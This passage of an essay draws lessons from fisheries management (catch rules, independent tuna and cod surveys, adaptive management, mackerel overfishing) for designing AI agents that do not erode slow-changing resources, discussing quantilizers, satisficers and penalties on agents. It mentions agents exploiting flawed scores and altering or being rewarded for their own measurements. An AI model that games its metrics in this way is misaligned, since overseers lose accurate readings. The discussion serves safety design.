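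The rule cannot be the whole explanation, since the commission had already cut the catch limit by about a fifth before adopting it. Fishing is also light, at about 55 percent of the rate that would give the maximum yield.

A broader comparison, *Identifying management actions that promote sustainable fisheries*, covered 288 fisheries around the world. Rebuilding plans, which sharply cut or stop fishing on a depleted stock, did the most to help overfished populations recover. Harvest control rules also helped, but their separate effect on biomass was small. Managers often introduce several measures together, which makes it hard to separate their effects.

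It also matters whether a rule is binding. *Effects of Management Tactics on Meeting Conservation Objectives* found that groundfish off western North America stayed closer to their targets under rules with a lower limit on stock size. In the United States, the law stops boats from targeting a stock that falls below its limit, while managers in British Columbia have more discretion. But most of the stocks with such limits were in the two US regions, so other regional differences could explain the result.

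Researchers disagree about how far the world's fisheries have recovered. *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status* reports that scientifically assessed stocks are increasing on average, and that harvest rates are three times higher in regions with less-developed management. In *Recovery of assessed global fish stocks remains uncertain*, Britten, Duarte and Worm (2021) object that such averages depend on how analysts combine very different stocks. The evidence that strong management helps is good, but it comes mostly from assessed stocks, which supply only about half of the world's marine catch.

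### Measurements the agent does not control

If nobody observes the slow variable, somebody has to start measuring it without relying on the output. Tuna scientists partly do this with genetics. They take tissue from young and adult fish and count how many parent-offspring pairs they find. If they sample J young fish and A adults at random from a population with N adults, they should find about

2JA/N

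pairs, because every young fish has two parents. With 1,000 of each, they would find about 20 pairs if there were 100,000 adults and 40 if there were 50,000. A skipper's talent for finding fish does not affect this count as it affects a catch rate.

The tuna rule also still uses catch rates, which have caused trouble. Scientists replaced the catch-rate series in 2022 because of technical problems (CCSBT 2025). The new series then gave high estimates for areas where nobody had fished, according to another CCSBT paper. In 2026 the scientists declared exceptional circumstances because the latest catch rate was so high, but kept their advice to raise the catch limit from 20,647 to 23,647 tonnes. They judged the risk low partly because catch rates were rising. That reason alone would be worrying after what happened with the northern cod, but the 2026 stock assessment also showed an improvement.

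Independent surveys need steady funding and upkeep. Fisheries and Oceans Canada lists no trawl survey results for northern cod in 2021 or 2022, and the 2025 survey was incomplete. For an AI agent, independence also means that the agent can't alter the measurement or earn a reward for a good reading, because otherwise the measurement becomes another proxy.

The agent must also act slowly enough for measurements to reveal a decline in time for managers to respond. Suppose yearly surveys estimate K with a standard error of 2. If K falls by 0.2 a year, it takes 17 surveys for the estimated trend to exceed twice its own standard error. If managers then need five years to respond, K falls by about 4.4 units in total. If K falls by 2 a year, four surveys are enough, but the total loss is 18. The safety margin for a catch of 9 is 10, so the fishery could survive only the slower decline.

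Designers could therefore limit how much an agent may change between measurements. This is similar to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition that a robot must work slowly enough between revisions of its score. Such a limit would severely restrict a coding agent that makes hundreds of changes a day if someone checks the software's maintainability only once a month. The approach appears untested on AI agents working with real slow variables.

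Surveys show that a variable is falling, but not why. In adaptive management, which Holling and Carl Walters developed in the 1970s and 1980s, managers treat policies as experiments and vary them to learn from the results. On Australia's North West Shelf, valuable fish had declined as trawling increased, and scientists did not know whether the trawls were taking too many fish or destroying the sponges and other seabed life the fish needed. In the 1980s managers closed some areas to trawling and left another open. The valuable fish and the seabed life increased in the closed areas and declined in the open one, which supported the habitat explanation.

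This method addresses both a missing variable and a missing observation. It would suit an agent whose work divides into separate parts, such as software modules or hospital departments, because some parts could continue without the agent as a comparison. It is much riskier for a single shared system, because an experiment large enough to reveal a threshold might also cross it.

### Taking less than the maximum

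A deliberate margin gives people time to discover any of these mistakes, and it can reduce output only slightly. The New Zealand Ministry of Fisheries (2011) advises that small sacrifices in yield can keep a stock well above the level that gives the maximum. In the fishery example, holding the stock at 60 instead of 50 reduces the catch by only 4 percent, from 10 to 9.6, and requires 20 percent less fishing. But a margin does not stop erosion, so it only postpones the problem unless someone uses the time to find the cause.

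AI researchers have proposed several ways to keep an agent from maximizing its objective. One is to build a satisficer, which accepts any option that is good enough. But a satisficer with a target catch of 8 could still choose a quota of 10, so the designer must add a preference for the option that uses the least. The BioBlue tests suggested that language models may not follow such instructions reliably.

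In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an agent that ranks ordinary actions, such as those people have taken before, by expected score and picks at random from the best fraction q. Its expected harm is at most 1/q times the average harm of the ordinary actions, or ten times the average if q is 0.1.

That guarantee is useful against strange, extreme plans but weak against slow erosion, because ordinary actions often cause the damage. If typical fishing reduces the seabed by 0.2 units a year, the bound still permits a loss of 2 units a year. If past quotas were spread evenly between 5 and 10, the best tenth would lie between 9.5 and 10, leaving a safety margin of at most 5. With q at 0.5, the quotas would average 8.75 and the margin 12.5.

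In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan tested a related method in simulations of traffic, epidemics and insulin treatment. They penalized agents for visiting different situations from those a trusted policy visits, and the agents exploited flawed scores less. The penalty would help protect a slow variable only if the description of each situation included that variable and the trusted policy did not erode it.

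Cox's warning against applying one technical fix regardless of local conditions holds for any method. The 40 and 80 percent reference points, for example, are defaults for stocks we know too little about, and have no special validity for soil, software or human skill.

### When competitors do not keep the margin

Several countries share the mackerel of the northeast Atlantic but have not agreed on a long-term rule. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) estimates in *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025) that catches have exceeded the scientific advice by 39 percent on average since 2010. By 2025 the spawning stock was below its limit.

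For 2026, ICES advised a mackerel catch of at most 174,357 tonnes. Norway, the United Kingdom, Iceland and the Faroe Islands agreed on 299,010 tonnes, according to WeAreAquaculture's *Norway, UK, Iceland and Faroe Islands agree to a 48% reduction*. NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026) put the expected total for the year at about 400,000 tonnes.

ICES forecast a 50 percent chance that the stock would be below its limit in 2027 if boats followed the advice, and a 57 percent chance if they took 299,010 tonnes. Even closing the fishery completely would have lowered the chance only to 39 percent. A single year's extra catch was tempting because it was valuable and added little risk, but taking extra every year had helped to use up the margin.

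The overfishing did not lead to a collapse in 2026. *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles* (Jonassen, 2026) reports that in September ICES raised its catch advice for 2027 to almost 352,000 tonnes because the stock estimate had improved.

A company whose agent keeps a margin might similarly lose business to one whose agent does not, while the shared resource erodes anyway. An enforceable limit on total use would remove much of that disadvantage. Tests should also include rivals that break the rules. The Marine and Freshwater Research Institute's *Norwegian spring-spawning herring* notes that the simulations behind the herring rule do not allow for catches that consistently exceed the advice. An agent tested only alongside rivals that follow the rules could pass every test and still help to exhaust the shared resource.
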